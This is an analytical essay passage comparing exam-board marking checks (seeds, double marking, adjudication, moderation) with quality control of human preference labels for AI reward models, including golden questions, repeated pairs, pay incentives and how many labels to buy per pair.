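A board also has to decide how many seeds an examiner can mark inaccurately before being stopped. Pinot de Moira simulated examiners who each marked 500 answers to a 27-mark GCSE English question. If the board stopped anyone who was more than six marks out on three seeds, it would stop 73% of examiners when seeds made up 10% of the work, 15% at 5%, and almost nobody at 2%. If it stopped anyone who was more than two marks out on a single seed, it would stop practically everyone, even with only five seeds each.

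These figures show how often each rule would stop a typical examiner in the study, because the simulation drew every examiner's errors from the same distribution. Pinot de Moira presents them as the chance of identifying an "errant marker", but they can't show how well a rule separates poor examiners from good ones, since a rule that stopped everyone would get the highest figure.

A short calculation can fill the gap. In the data behind the simulation, examiners were off by more than six marks on 7% of answers. Suppose a poor examiner is off by that much on 20%.

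| Seeds | Misses that stop an examiner | Typical examiners stopped | Poor examiners stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 25% | 90% |
| 25 | 4 | 9% | 77% |
| 25 | 5 | 3% | 58% |
| 50 | 7 | 6% | 90% |

With 25 seeds, even the middle rule stops 9% of typical examiners and fails to stop nearly a quarter of poor ones. With 50, the board can stop nine in ten poor examiners and only 6% of typical ones. At the usual rate, an examiner who marks only 100 answers meets about five seeds, which is too few. Stopping examiners after one miss would remove 67% of poor examiners and 30% of typical ones, while waiting for two misses would remove only 26% of poor ones.

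Seeding does little for candidates' marks directly, because about 19 answers in 20 aren't seeds. Pinot de Moira concludes that its main use is to find examiners who need retraining. The benefit therefore depends on how well the retraining works and on whether the board rechecks the marks those examiners had already given.

### How seeds go wrong

The definitive mark may be wrong. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* explains that senior examiners sometimes set these marks together and sometimes alone, and Rhead and colleagues found that boards keep no formal record of who set each one. If the definitive mark is 12 and most examiners give 9, the senior examiner may have made the mistake, and a board that doesn't check could retrain examiners who were right.

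Other seeds have no single right mark. On an ambiguous answer of the kind Morin and colleagues studied, an examiner may fail the check by giving a mark that a senior colleague would have defended. Boards may be able to spot such seeds in advance. *The interrelations of features of questions, mark schemes and examinee responses* examined panels of senior examiners setting definitive marks. In all five subjects, the time a panel spent discussing an answer and the amount of disagreement strongly predicted how well examiners later agreed on it. A board could record the discussion time and disagreement when it sets the mark, then allow a wider tolerance for contested answers or replace them.

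Seeds from the same question may also test examiners unequally. In *Seeds of Doubt*, Pinot de Moira (2013) analysed about 53,000 of the 5.3 million seed marks that AQA recorded in 2012. The number of marks available explained some of the variation in the gaps between examiners' marks and definitive marks. Of the remaining variation, 61% was between individual markings, not between questions or papers. The analysis didn't separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the examiner, so the 61% doesn't measure how much seeds differ. It does mean that improving the worst questions would leave most of the disagreement in place.

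Examiners can remember seeds. Rhead and colleagues note that on some systems, senior examiners who helped to set the definitive marks later meet the same seeds when marking. Other examiners get feedback on a seed, including its mark, and may then see it again. In both cases, their marking will look more consistent than it is, so the seed will no longer work as a check. This is likely to be worse in AI labelling, where a project may run for months and labellers can swap notes online.

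The seeds for a ten-mark question may all have definitive marks between 3 and 7. A cautious examiner who never gives less than 3 or more than 7 could pass every one, even though this habit harms the best candidates. Rhead and colleagues recommend including answers that deserve zero and full marks. Some questions may also have no seeds at all. One exam paper they examined had more than 20 questions, many of them optional, but only 11 had any seed data.

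The remaining problem comes from using seeds to judge the exam board as well as the examiner. Ofqual's consistency figures come mostly from seeds, and Rhead and colleagues tested several thresholds for flagging papers with poor marking. The strictest flagged 27% of the 453 papers and the most lenient 3%. A board could improve the marking of a flagged paper, but choosing easier seeds would be cheaper. If examiners match the definitive mark on 90% of easy seeds and 50% of hard ones, a board that uses equal numbers of each will report 70% agreement. With nine easy seeds for every hard one, it will report 86% for the same marking.

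In their first report on these measures, from 2016, Rhead and colleagues warned that removing seeds with high failure rates would improve the figures but weaken the monitoring, because a seed that many examiners fail may expose a misunderstanding. They also suspected that some long-question seeds with perfect agreement were blank answers. A labelling company that advertises its workers' accuracy on questions it chose itself has the same incentive to remove the ones they often get wrong, and no regulator asks for its data.

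### Why unclear pairs make poor seeds

In AI labelling, a seed is usually called a golden question. An expert chooses the better response in advance, and the developer counts how often the labeller makes the same choice. Liu and colleagues worked out how much a developer can learn about a labeller's effort from this count. They used their model of carelessness described earlier, in which a labeller considers a share $\eta$ of pairs properly and flips a coin for the rest.

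A coin flip matches the expert half the time. A careful choice matches more often if people generally agree about the pair. Liu and colleagues measure this with $c$, which is 1 when everyone, including the expert, would choose the same response, and 0 when preferences are evenly split. A careful choice matches with probability $(1+c)/2$, so over a mixture of careful choices and coin flips the probability is

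$$P(\text{match}) = \eta\,\frac{1+c}{2} + (1-\eta)\,\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1+c\eta}{2}$$

Effort appears only in the product $c\eta$. If $c$ is small, a large change in effort barely changes the number of matches.

Suppose a developer wants to distinguish a labeller who considers every pair ($\eta = 1$) from one who flips a coin on a fifth of them ($\eta = 0.8$). The developer is willing to accuse 5% of careful labellers wrongly and wants to catch 80% of the others. If $p$ and $q$ are the two labellers' chances of a match, the usual formula for the number of seeds is

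$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p(1-p)} + 0.842\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{p-q}\right)^2$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The table gives the results for three values of $c$. The second column shows how one-sided people's preferences would have to be, if every pair were equally clear and the expert were a typical person.

| $c$ | People who prefer the more popular response | Matches if $\eta = 1$ | Matches if $\eta = 0.8$ | Seeds needed |
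|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77% | 65% | 62% | about 1,580 |
| 0.46 | 84% | 73% | 68% | about 590 |
| 0.9 | 97% | 95% | 86% | about 50 |

At $c = 0.3$, after 1,580 seeds, the careful labeller will have about 1,027 matches and the other about 980. Chance typically moves each total by about 19, so with fewer seeds the two would be hard to tell apart. The middle row shows what to expect if InstructGPT's labellers, who agreed 73% of the time, were all working carefully.

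Liu and colleagues use the example of a labeller who judges 1,000 pairs a week. If 5% of the pairs were seeds, collecting 50 clear ones would take a week, but collecting 1,580 unclear ones would take more than seven months, by which time the project might well be over.

They also calculated how many of a labeller's choices an ideal checker would need to inspect if it knew exactly what proportion of people preferred each response. Three public preference datasets required between 100 and 500 choices. A fourth, in which most pairs were clear, required far fewer. An ideal checker does better than a plain count of matches partly because it can give clear pairs more weight. The figures are a best case because no real expert has this knowledge. The figures also depend on reward models, which the researchers used to estimate people's preferences when a dataset didn't record them.

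Liu and colleagues conclude that expert checking is impractical, because a company that could pay experts to inspect hundreds of choices per labeller every week could pay them to do the labelling. This is a good argument against auditing each person's ordinary work, but it is weaker against seeds, because one set of seeds can test everybody. With 40 labellers, 300 shared seeds would take 300 expert judgements, whereas auditing 300 choices from each labeller would take 12,000. However, the labellers would spend time on pairs that already had answers, and a seed is more likely to leak as more people see it.

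Some seeds can penalise careful labellers. In the formula, $c$ is negative when most people prefer the response that the expert thinks is worse. Suppose that 70% of careful labellers prefer a response because it has impressive web links, but the links are dead. A careful labeller will then match the expert 30% of the time, less often than the 50% expected from flipping a coin. A developer who treated matches as a measure of effort would reward the coin-flipper. Such pairs are useful for finding out what labellers need to learn, but not for deciding whom to dismiss.

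### Showing the same pair twice

Liu and colleagues propose doing without the expert. The developer shows a labeller some pairs twice, some time apart, and counts how often the two choices match. If the labeller flipped a coin, they will match half the time. If the labeller considered the pair properly, they will nearly always match, except that people sometimes change their minds. Liu and colleagues represent this with $\delta$, the chance that a careful labeller has no stable preference and in effect picks at random the second time:

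$$P(\text{same choice twice}) = \frac{1+(1-\delta)\eta}{2}$$

This is the earlier formula with $1-\delta$ in place of $c$. If $\delta$ is 0.1, about 50 repeated pairs will check a labeller as well as 50 very clear seeds would, even if people disagree about which reply in each pair is better. A labeller who always prefers the brisk reply about the presentation, or always the sympathetic one, will pass whether or not an expert would agree.

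The advantage depends on $\delta$ being small, and Liu and colleagues assumed values for it when they compared the two methods. The inconsistent ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found suggest $\delta$ may be large for subtle pairs. In the worst case, a person's preference varies from day to day as much as preferences vary between people. If 77% of people choose response A, and each labeller also chooses A on 77% of occasions, two careful choices by the same labeller will match only 65% of the time. The developer would then be back to needing about 1,580 pairs.

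The formula also assumes that a labeller who considered a pair properly the first time is certain to do so again, which may make the method look worse than it is. If attention instead varies at random from one showing to the next, a labeller with an $\eta$ of 0.8 will consider both showings properly for only 64% of repeated pairs. Carelessness would then be easier to detect, and with a $\delta$ of 0.1 about 20 repeats would be enough.

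The developer should swap the order of the responses the second time. A labeller who always clicks on the first response will then contradict themselves every time, instead of looking perfectly consistent. The repeats also need to be far enough apart that labellers don't remember what they chose.

Exam boards already have some data for a test like this. *Quality of marking*, a guide for boards that submit marking data to the regulator, asks them to include every occasion when an examiner marked the same seed more than once. But consistency alone is not enough for an exam, because an examiner who is always four marks too harsh would pass a repeat test and still give candidates the wrong marks.

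### A trial of golden questions

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested seeds on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each person saw nine prompts, many of them requests for help with something harmful, and chose the safer of two responses to each. Two of the nine were golden questions. Anyone who got both right earned a bonus of half the basic payment, and the researchers told participants in the instructions that the bonus depended on a check that looked like the other questions.

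Half the participants had two ordinary-looking golden questions with very clear answers. The other half had the same two questions with an added line telling them which response to select, a type of attention check common in surveys. The researchers then compared how accurately people who passed and people who failed answered the other seven questions.

| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
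|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People selected by either check did somewhat better on the rest of the task. The researchers conclude that ordinary-looking questions work better, but the evidence for this is weak. With seven questions, one answer is worth 14 percentage points, so even the larger gap is less than one question per person. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points. With 45 people in each half, chance alone would typically move that difference by about 5 points or more, assuming people answer about 90% of questions correctly and independently.

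Some careful people may also have failed the check because of how the instruction was added. In one case, it told participants to select a response that explained how to humiliate a former partner on social media, although the task was to choose the safer response. The instruction came at the end of the user's prompt, so a conscientious reader might have taken it as part of the text to be judged. Raters can therefore fail a check that looks nothing like the work for reasons other than carelessness.

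Two seeds are also very few. A rater who guessed between two answers on every question would pass both seeds a quarter of the time, and one who guessed on a fifth of the questions and answered the rest correctly would pass both 81% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred seeds in practice, partly because dishonest workers can identify a small set more easily.

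### Paying for careful work

Some bad labels are deliberate. Liu and colleagues quote an online post by someone who claimed to have earned almost \$2,000 on the labelling platform Outlier. The writer was surprised by the amount of low-quality work and described people who tried to cheat the system and then complained when they lost their accounts and pay. One anonymous post can't show how common such cheating is, but it describes a problem that exam boards rarely need to plan for. Most examiners are teachers who understand how a wrong mark can affect a pupil, whereas a labeller may never learn what a label is for.

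One response is to make pay depend on the checks. In their paper on self-consistency, Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing with pay that rises steadily with the proportion of matches. They ask how close each comes to an ideal arrangement where the company can see exactly how much care a labeller takes.

A labeller who expects to earn a bonus comfortably can put in less effort, and using more seeds doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose a labeller needs 45 matches out of 50 to earn the bonus and currently expects 49. They can relax a little because the bonus is still almost certain. They will keep relaxing until the risk of losing it outweighs the effort saved, which leaves them just above the pass mark. With more seeds, luck matters less, so the labeller can safely move closer to the pass mark. Some risk of missing the bonus always remains, and workers who dislike risk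 will want higher pay to accept it.

As the number of seeds $n$ grows, the company's loss compared with the ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ with a bonus and $1/n$ with steadily rising pay. Going from 100 seeds to 400 would cut the loss by about 56% with a bonus and 75% with rising pay. These are long-run rates, so we can't use them to tell which scheme is better with 50 seeds. According to the golden-question paper, an advantage of the bonus is that a company can use the pass mark to set a minimum level of care. Rising pay gives it less control over how much care each labeller takes.

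Both results depend on the assumptions that labellers know the rules and must take more care to do better on the checks. The second assumption fails if a labeller can get the right answers from a chatbot in a few seconds. Tying pay to the checks then gives labellers a stronger reason to use one.

### Clear seeds or typical ones

Liu and colleagues want golden questions with obvious answers because they are checking whether a labeller is trying, and unclear pairs show little about that. Rhead and colleagues are checking whether an examiner is competent, so they want seeds that are as varied and as difficult as ordinary work. A board that tests examiners only on easy answers will learn nothing about how they mark hard ones.

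Pinot de Moira describes seeds as clear examples of a particular score, chosen to illustrate the mark scheme. An answer can be a clear example of 9 out of 16 and still take skill to mark, because the examiner has to know the difference between Level 3 and Level 4. Preference pairs have no equivalent, because when 97% of people choose the same response, the other is usually bad in a way that anyone would notice.

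The golden-question paper recommends seeds that have near-certain answers and also follow the same distribution as the other pairs. These requirements conflict, because the clearest pairs in a dataset can't be typical of it. This matters because labellers can pay partial attention. Someone who reads only the first line of each response may get nearly all the obvious pairs right and do little better than chance on the rest. They would pass a check that uses clear seeds, yet supply poor labels for the pairs where a developer most needs human judgement.

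Some pairs are hard to judge at a glance but have a definite answer. For example, a fluent response might give the wrong year for a battle, while a plainer one gives the right year. A labeller who checks the year will choose correctly, but one who skims often won't, so the pair tests both care and competence. These seeds take work to write or find, and they exist only for qualities such as accuracy and following instructions. The repeat test works better for tone or taste.

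A developer can also use typical pairs to measure the quality of the dataset rather than of each labeller. Suppose experts judge 300 randomly chosen pairs, and the developer divides these among 40 labellers. Each labeller gets only seven or eight pairs, so the developer learns almost nothing about any one person. But if labellers match the experts 73% of the time, the standard error of the overall rate is only about 2.6 percentage points. An exam board would also have to check each examiner, because it has to protect that examiner's candidates. A developer mainly needs to know how good the labels are on average and can save the clear seeds for finding people who aren't trying.

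### Labellers who pass the checks

Even a developer who uses both clear seeds and repeated pairs will miss some kinds of bad labelling.

| Labeller | Clear seeds | Repeated pairs, order swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Fails | Fails |
| Always clicks the first response | Fails | Fails |
| Reads only the first line | Mostly passes | Passes if the first lines differ enough |
| Always prefers the longer response | Passes if the longer one is usually better | Passes |
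| Copies a chatbot's choice | Mostly passes | Mostly passes |

The labeller who prefers longer responses is perfectly consistent, so repeating pairs will never expose the bias. Seeds can expose it, but only if the developer includes pairs in which the shorter response is clearly better. A developer has to suspect a bias before choosing seeds to detect it, which is another reason to use a wide range of seeds, as Rhead and colleagues advise for exams.

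Labellers who use a chatbot are harder to detect because chatbots judge clear seeds well. Suppose a chatbot chooses the right response on 98% of clear seeds, and the developer flags anyone who misses six or more out of about 50. A labeller who copies the chatbot would be flagged less than once in 1,000 attempts, while a careful person who gets 95% right would be flagged about 4% of the time. The copied labels may be fairly accurate, but the developer is paying for human preferences and getting a model's. Clear seeds can't reveal this on close questions of tone or values, where the developer most wants to know what people think. Seeds that people judge correctly and chatbots don't would help, but the developer would have to keep replacing them as chatbots improved.

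Developers can introduce a model's preferences into the data by letting a reward model choose the seeds. In the golden-question trial, the two seeds were pairs on which a reward model was almost completely certain. The researchers chose the other seven pairs partly because a reward model strongly favoured the response that people had originally preferred. "Accuracy" in the trial therefore meant agreeing with both the earlier labellers and a model. The researchers checked the general method on six datasets. In most of them, when they looked at the 10% of pairs the model was most certain about, it agreed with the recorded preference more than 90% of the time. But in at least one of the six, the recorded preferences came from GPT-4, so agreement there shows only that two models tended to prefer the same responses.

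A confident reward model can also be wrong, as Anthropic's was when it preferred sophisticated but misleading answers to admissions of ignorance. If a developer used pairs like these as golden questions, labellers who noticed the misleading claims would lose their bonus, and the next reward model would be trained on the judgments of those who missed them. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts filter the model's choices, which would catch many such errors. The experts should judge the pairs without seeing which response the model preferred, because they might otherwise lean towards agreeing with it, as team leaders do with the marks they see.

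## Second marking, moderation and adjudication

Hidden pre-marked items can reveal an unreliable examiner, but they don't correct most of the marks that examiner has given. A second judgement of the same answer can improve its mark but roughly doubles the cost, so exam boards and AI developers have to decide which work is worth judging twice.

### Blind or sighted, averaged or overruled

Suppose one examiner gives the war essay 11 out of 16, and a second, marking blind (without seeing the first mark), gives it 15. In sighted second marking, the second examiner would see the 11 and might move towards it, giving perhaps 13. The examiners would seem to agree more closely because the gap between their marks would halve, but the second mark would add less information. If examiners are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the average of two blind marks has a typical error 29% smaller than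 a single mark would have. If the second examiner always moves halfway towards the first mark, the reduction is only 21%.

The board also needs a rule for turning two marks into one. In double marking, as Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) defines it, both marks count, so this essay, marked 11 and 15, would get the average, 13. English boards normally use the more senior examiner's mark instead, so if that examiner gave the 15, the essay gets 15. A board that averages accepts that examiners can legitimately differ, while one that defers assumes that the senior examiner is closer to the right mark.

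In 1949, Wiseman combined four examiners' quick overall marks for essays by children taking the 11-plus, a selection exam. Wiseman didn't expect the examiners to agree, but argued that as long as each was consistent, their different views gave a truer all-round picture of the child. Cox objected in 1967 that this was only a way to get the same mark every time. Pilliner replied that Cox would be right only if examiners were very consistent with themselves and strongly disagreed with each other. When they broadly agree, the average reflects what they have in common. Labellers with opposite tastes are closer to the case in which Cox would be right.

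### The Spearman–Brown formula

If one rater's marks have a reliability of $\rho$, meaning the expected correlation between two raters who mark the same work, the average of $k$ raters' marks has a reliability of

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho$ = 0.50 and two raters, this is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Averaging the raters' marks increases reliability because it partly cancels their unrelated errors while preserving differences in the quality of the work.

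| Reliability of one rater | Two raters | Three raters | Four raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Each extra rater improves reliability less than the one before, and the gain is small when marking is already reliable. The formula assumes that raters are equally reliable and their errors are independent, so it doesn't account for habits they share, such as rewarding neat handwriting.

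Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to decide how many raters they need. A reliability of 0.75 requires $3(1-\rho)/\rho$ raters, rounded up. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively language models can draw, estimated $\rho$ from a pilot with 30 drawings. The best estimate for creativity implied about seven ratings per drawing, but an estimate from such a small pilot could easily be wrong, so the researchers planned for the lowest plausible $\rho$ and collected 12.

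### Why England did not adopt double marking

In 1971 Lucas compared the reliability of one, two, three and four markers on a biology essay question. Adding a second marker improved reliability the most, and the third and fourth added smaller but statistically significant gains, as the formula predicts. Head had earlier found that the marks of two biology teachers correlated at 0.64 on average, and that averages of two teachers' marks correlated at 0.84. The formula gives only 0.78, but some of the averages Head compared may have had a teacher in common, which would raise the correlation.

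Results like these encouraged several exam boards to double mark the more subjective subjects in the 1960s and 1970s. One board calculated in 1969 that about 6% of its O-level English language candidates would have received a different grade if it had used only one of their two marks.

Later studies found smaller benefits from double marking. Fearnley (2005) had examiners mark 100 scripts from GCSE English and AS business studies. The average of two examiners' marks was only slightly closer to a senior examiner's mark than one examiner's mark was. Pairing examiners at random significantly improved agreement for at most a quarter of them, and made it worse for one. Black analysed 512,224 marks that examiners gave to seeds in six subjects. Double marking improved reliability only slightly and would hardly have changed how many candidates got the right grade.

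Ofqual suggests that changes in the exams since the 1980s may explain the difference. This is plausible because, as the table above shows, more tightly structured questions leave less error for a second examiner to remove. Fearnley's comparison with the senior examiner's mark may also have hidden some of the benefit. If that mark contains as much error as anyone else's, averaging two examiners' marks reduces the typical error by 29% but the typical gap from the senior examiner's mark by only 13%.

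The practical objections were stronger. Boards processed about 16 million scripts in summer 2012 and already had trouble recruiting enough examiners to mark them once. Marking everything twice would have required twice as many examiners from the same pool, and many of the new ones would have been inexperienced. Examiners' pay is one of a board's largest costs, so schools would have faced higher fees. The essay subjects that stood to gain the most were also the hardest to recruit for. Ofqual concluded that better questions and mark schemes would improve reliability for far less money. Seeds are also cheaper than second marking, since they add only about a twentieth to an examiner's work.

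On-screen marking has removed some of the obstacles to double marking, because two examiners can mark the same answer at the same time and a board can choose which items to mark twice. AQA, for example, uses two examiners for long answers.

### Third raters in American tests

American testing programmes have used second raters more, especially for essays. Typically, two people score an essay on a short scale, such as 1 to 6, and the programme averages or adds their scores if they are no more than one point apart. If the gap is larger, a third rater, often a more senior one, reads the essay in a step called adjudication. For GRE essays, ETS has replaced one of the first two people with a computer program. A second person reads the essay only if the program and the first person disagree, and the final score is then the average of the two people's scores.

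Programmes differ in how they use the third score. If the first two raters give 2 and 5 and the third gives 4, the average of all three is 3.67. Some programmes average the third score with the nearer of the other two, which gives 4.5, and others use the third score alone.

If all three raters' errors follow the same normal distribution, averaging the third score with the nearer of the first two is less accurate than averaging all three. Suppose that the first two scores are three standard deviations of a single rater's error apart. The typical error of their average is 0.71 times a single rater's, the same as when the two scores are close together. Averaging all three scores reduces this to 0.58, whereas averaging the third with the nearer one raises it to 1.09, because the true score is probably somewhere between the first two and this rule pulls the result towards one of them. Discarding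 the outlying score makes sense only if a large gap usually means that one rater has made a serious mistake, such as missing a page.

### Moderating a school's marks

In some subjects, teachers mark part of the qualification themselves, such as the long coursework essay in A-level history. The exam board checks these marks by moderation. A moderator takes a sample of the school's work and compares the teacher's marks with the board's standard. If the differences are within a set tolerance, the board accepts all the school's marks. If they are larger but follow a pattern, the board adjusts the marks of the whole group, including pupils whose work the moderator never saw.

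Suppose the work is marked out of 40 and the sample looks like this:

| Teacher's mark | Moderator's mark |
|---|---|
| 35 | 31 |
| 30 | 27 |
| 25 | 23 |
| 20 | 19 |
| 15 | 15 |

The teacher marks the better essays generously and the weakest one accurately. Multiplying the teacher's mark by 0.8 and adding 3 gives the moderator's marks exactly, though real samples never fit a formula this neatly. Under this adjustment, a pupil outside the sample who got 28 would now get 25.

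Like the severity corrections described earlier, this adjustment can't put the pupils in a different order. If the moderator finds that the order is wrong throughout the sample, someone has to mark all the work again. Moderation is also usually sighted, meaning that moderators see the teacher's marks and comments.

### Majority votes on preference pairs

A developer can't average two preference labels when one labeller chooses A and the other chooses B, but it can take a majority vote of three. If each labeller is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be right on 51.2% of pairs and exactly two on 38.4%, so the majority will be right on about 90%.

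Adjudication gives the same result as a majority vote of three labellers on every pair, for less money. The first two labellers agree on 68% of pairs, where a third vote couldn't change the outcome. Asking for a third label only on the other 32% uses an average of 2.32 labels per pair instead of 3. If the third person is an expert who is right 95% of the time, accuracy rises to 94%. Most of the remaining errors are pairs on which the first two labellers made the same mistake, so the expert never sees them.

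For training data, though, much of the money spent on adjudication goes to pairs of responses that are close in quality, where a wrong label does little harm. Adjudication is more useful when two labellers disagree because one noticed a factual error that the other missed.

Developers differ in how many labels they collect. In its summarisation project, OpenAI usually collected one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs, although taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with its researchers from 72% to 77%. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four labels per pair but picked one at random for each pair, to imitate typical data collection for RLHF.

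The chip company NVIDIA, by contrast, filters out disagreement between labellers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 pairs of responses. Three to five labellers judged each pair, choosing the response they preferred and saying how much better it was. The researchers kept the three labels that agreed most and removed pairs on which even those three differed widely. For the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), similar checks led NVIDIA and its supplier to discard about half of all annotations.

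Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the finished dataset, but this is weak evidence of how reliable the labellers were. If five people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three will always match, and keeping only those three will produce perfect agreement. The effect is weaker in NVIDIA's data, because the scale has six levels of preference and some pairs had only three labellers, but it still raises the kappa. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured a weighted kappa of only 0.39 for HelpSteer2 before filtering, although they inferred the preferences from ratings.

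Many publications don't give enough detail for readers to notice such problems. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 1,603 papers on language processing. The papers often left out agreement figures and how the researchers had settled disagreements. To test the method, the team also analysed 41 papers by hand. Two people recorded the details of each labelling task and discussed their differences, and a third settled any that remained. The manual analysis cost about €6,300 for 72 tasks, or nearly €90 each.

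### More labels or more pairs

With a budget of 30,000 labels, a developer can label 10,000 pairs three times each or 30,000 pairs once. If labellers are right 80% of the time, a majority vote gives about 9,000 correct labels and 1,000 wrong ones, while single labels give 24,000 correct and 6,000 wrong.

As a rough guide, a correct label pushes the reward model in the right direction and a wrong one pushes it equally hard in the wrong direction. If single labels are correct 80% of the time, their average push is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. A majority vote of three labels raises this to 0.79, or 32% more. Using those three labels on three different pairs instead improves precision by 73%, because random variation in the average push shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Single labels are therefore better by this estimate, and they also cover a wider range of prompts.

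Experiments on other tasks mostly support this. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, trained three models on tasks such as recognising offensive text, using either 12,000 examples labelled once or 4,000 labelled three times. Training on single labels did better in every case. On the offensive text task, average accuracy was 81.5% with single labels and 80.4% with majority votes.

Chen and colleagues also tried a compromise. They trained a model on 10,000 examples with one label each, then used their remaining 2,000 labels to get two more opinions on each of the 1,000 examples whose labels differed most from the model's predictions. This did about as well as single labels on offensive text (81.6%) and slightly better on judging whether one sentence follows from another (59.1% against 58.7%). *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) likewise found that choosing which labels to recheck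 works better than rechecking at random.

Collecting only one label per example is less attractive when labellers are often wrong. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, calculated that one label per example is best once workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. The earlier estimate for InstructGPT's labellers, between 73% and 84%, is mostly below this. But the threshold comes from an upper limit on the model's error, so one label may still be best below it. The paper also reports an experiment with simulated workers, in which only a fifth knew the answers and the rest guessed. A standard method did better with up to five labels per image, while the paper's own method, which estimates how good each worker is, still did best with one.

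The best choice of labels also depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared cheap labels at \$0.10 with accurate ones at \$1. Buying only cheap labels worked best with \$64 or less, and buying only accurate ones worked best with more than \$1,024. A mixture was best for some budgets in between. Once a developer can afford enough accurate examples to teach a model the task, cheap labels add little. These amounts apply only to the classification tasks in that study.

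None of these experiments trained reward models, for which the evidence is less direct. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gained almost nothing by adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set, whereas 290,000 pairs from a curated collection were enough to beat the best earlier open model. Adding more pairs can therefore fail to improve a reward model, but this doesn't show that second labels are worth buying, because the curation combined human and AI judgement in several ways and the unchecked pairs were not fresh labels from the same people.

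Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summarisation data. A mixture of high-agreement and low-agreement pairs produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement pairs produced a clearly worse one than any other set. Keeping only the pairs everyone agrees on is therefore not the best use of extra labels. But the four sets were the same size regardless of what their labels had cost, so the study doesn't show whether the money for extra labels would have been better spent on new pairs.

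A developer that buys several labels per pair can train on every vote instead of just the majority choice. When Zhang and colleagues did this with one dataset, the reward model became less confident. On pairs where labellers agreed, it gave their choice an average probability of 0.67, compared with 0.79 after training on majority votes. Both versions still treated many split pairs much like agreed ones, so recording legitimate splits doesn't guarantee that a standard reward model will learn them.

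A fairer test would compare a reward model trained on 30,000 pairs labelled once with one trained on 10,000 pairs labelled three times, with the same labellers doing both. Until someone does this, single labels are the better default if labellers are reasonably accurate and new pairs are cheap. Generating two more responses costs very little, but a realistic medical case written by a doctor is expensive, and a second label on it may be better value than a new case.

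### Labels for evaluation sets and seeds

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that when comparing two models that sort items into two categories, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better model, provided the budget is large enough. Researchers often collect more labels per item for evaluation than for training, since errors in an evaluation set distort every result that depends on it. This may be a mistake if they only want to find out which of two models is better.

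The reasoning resembles the comparison of 10,000 and 30,000 pairs. If labellers are right with probability $q$, a majority of three increases the measured gap between two models by a factor of

$$1 + 2q(1-q)$$

Taking the majority of three labels per item improves precision by a factor of at most 1.5, while labelling three times as many items improves it by a factor of 1.73. Dorner and Hardt list exceptions, including cases where new items are expensive or label errors favour the worse model. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real ratings of AI outputs, where rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

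Several labels are more useful when the score itself matters. If a model is right on 90% of items and single labels are right on 80%, the model will match the labels only 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A majority of three raises this to 82%, still below the true 90%. It is cheaper to get extra labels for only a random part of the set and use them to estimate the labellers' accuracy. The score can then be corrected: (0.74 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.90.

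A developer also needs more labels per item to measure the range of opinion. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, describe simulations based on ratings of offensive or unsafe text. Adding items helped most when the aim was to match the majority, but capturing the range of opinion often took more than ten raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that allowing for individual raters' habits can increase the number of raters needed per item, in one case from 9 to 20.

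The case for several labels is strongest for seeds, because developers use them to judge labellers. If one labeller who is right 80% of the time sets the answers, about ten of every 50 seeds will be wrong, and careful labellers will lose marks for answering those seeds correctly. If the developer asks three such labellers and keeps only the pairs on which all three agree, about half the pairs will remain, and 98% of those will have the right answer. Shared mistakes can still get through, so an expert should check the remaining pairs too. The extra cost is small because the same seeds can test every labeller.

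### Can a developer moderate labellers?

Moderation suits labellers who give ratings, because a developer can correct a consistently harsh labeller's scores in the way an exam board scales an examiner's marks. A developer might be able to adjust strength of preference in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that labellers from one of NVIDIA's suppliers more often called a response "better" or "much better", while those from the other more often chose "slightly better". But the second supplier's labellers judged responses to prompts in other languages, and those responses may have been closer in quality. NVIDIA would need both groups to label some of the same pairs before it could adjust either group's answers.

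Plain choices between A and B leave much less to adjust. Suppose an expert checks 100 of a labeller's 1,000 choices and disagrees with 20. About 180 of the other 900 are probably wrong too, but the check doesn't show which ones, and reversing one at random is four times as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Reversing them all would help only if the labeller was wrong more than half the time, perhaps because they misunderstood which button meant A.

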